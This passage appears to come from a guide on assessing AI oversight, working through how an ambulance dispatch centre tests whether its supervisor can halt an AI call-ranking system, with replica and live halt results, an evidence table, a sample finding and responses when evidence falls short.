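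The centre will not let anyone halt all twelve consoles at a busy hour, because a fault could delay an ambulance for someone whose heart has stopped. The assessor accepts this and gathers four other kinds of evidence.

The first substitute is a witnessed halt on a replica. Technicians replay the 90 calls from the centre's busiest hour last year at twice the speed. Recorded callers don't hang up and ring again after a long wait, as real ones might, so the assessor adds one repeat call for every five recorded calls, bringing the load to 216 calls an hour. Twelve dispatchers work the consoles while the supervisor carries out ten halts at random times, some with the ranking server frozen and some with a script that keeps sending new rankings after the halt click.

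The slowest halt takes 7.4 seconds, and no calls are lost. Working manually, the dispatchers assign an ambulance to every top-priority call within 70 seconds, under the 90-second limit. Ten successes rule out only failure probabilities above 26%, so the technicians also run 299 automated halts overnight, at two minutes each. All of them succeed, which rules out failure probabilities above 1% for the replica.

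The next step is a live halt of the AI ranking at one console, from 2:30 to 3:30 on a Tuesday morning, when about six calls an hour arrive. The supervisor sends every call to that console, while a colleague at the next one keeps the ranking on and can take over. The test lasts an hour because a ten-minute halt would have a 37% chance of receiving no calls, and because it needs to cover the 3:00 server restart for updates, which could turn the ranking back on.

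The console switches in 3.1 seconds, compared with 2.9 on the replica under the same load. This is within the 10% difference the parties agreed to accept. The console stays in manual mode through the restart, and an ordinary dispatcher's account can neither start nor end the halt.

The centre's outage logs cover two years and four failures of the ranking service, the busiest of which happened when 70 calls an hour were coming in. The telephone exchange's separate records show that the dispatchers dealt with every call. But during the busiest failure, the screens kept displaying the last ranking for 11 minutes before staff noticed, and about 13 new calls went to the bottom of the list in that time.

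Finally, in a design review, reviewers compare the network diagram with the firewall's records and find a connection missing from the diagram. The system also sends its rankings to a neighbouring ambulance service, and the supervisor's click does not stop them. The technicians built the replica from the same diagram, so halting it any number of times would not have revealed the connection.

| Claim | Main evidence | Second kind of evidence | Result |
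|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Live halt of one console | Design review of account permissions | Supported |
| Time | Replica halts | Live timing of one console | Supported up to 216 calls an hour |
| Completeness | None sufficient | Replica, live halt and design review | Fails for the neighbouring service; partly supported elsewhere |
| Safe state | Replica halts with dispatchers | Outage logs | Supported |
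| Hold | Live halt through the nightly restart | Design review of restart settings | Supported |
| Independence | Replica with a frozen server and a misbehaving script | Design review | Supported |
| Human readiness | Outage logs | None | Not supported |

The assessor could word the finding like this:

> The evidence supports the claim that the supervisor can return all twelve consoles to manual dispatch within 10 seconds. That evidence consists mainly of halts on a replica, at up to 216 calls an hour, and one live halt of a single console at about six calls an hour. The assessor did not see all twelve live consoles halt together, or any live halt at a busy hour. The halt does not stop the rankings sent to the neighbouring service, and staff once took 11 minutes to notice a frozen ranking. The centre may use the system only with the connection to that service closed and with a working alarm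 for frozen rankings. This finding applies to the software and settings with the attached fingerprints. It expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the stop command, the consoles or the login service changes.

The expiry date is only a few months away because the successful live halt has made a better test possible. The centre has now seen one console return safely to manual dispatch, so it has much less reason to refuse a halt of all twelve at the same quiet hour. The alarm also needs a separate test, in which someone freezes the ranking on the replica without warning and times how long the dispatchers take to respond.

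### When nothing suffices

Sometimes a claim remains unsupported and nobody can offer a better test. A supplier may refuse to reveal what runs on its servers, or a provider may be unable to show which version it tested. A refusal is itself informative, and the FRC treats a company's refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence. Two kinds of evidence may also conflict, as when a replica halts in 3 seconds but the live system's log records 40. An assessor who chose the better figure would be guessing. The FRC requires an auditor in that position to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict.

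The mildest response is to restrict how the deployer uses the system, but a restriction helps only if it keeps the system out of conditions the evidence does not cover. If the ambulance centre promised to turn off the AI ranking whenever calls exceeded 100 an hour, it would be relying on a live halt at a busy hour, which nobody has seen. Leaving the ranking off from the start of the shift on New Year's Eve would avoid the need for that halt.

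Another response is to add a safeguard that is easier to test than the original halt. The centre could install a physical switch that cuts the link between the ranking server and the consoles. It could also display the call-takers' own order beside the AI's at all times, so that dispatchers would still have the manual list if the halt failed.

If a failed halt could cause serious harm and neither approach is enough, the assessor should refuse to approve the system. Refusal can also do harm, because a good ranking system may get ambulances to some patients sooner. That is a reason to look harder for a safe restriction, but not to treat weak evidence as sufficient.

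The effect of a refusal depends on who is assessing. Under Annex VII, a notified body must refuse a certificate if the system does not meet the requirements, and must give detailed reasons. The ambulance centre's case involves no notified body, so its assessor can block the system only if the centre has agreed to be bound by the result. The simplest way to arrange this is a clause in the purchase contract that keeps the system out of service and withholds the provider's final payment until the assessor has approved the halt.
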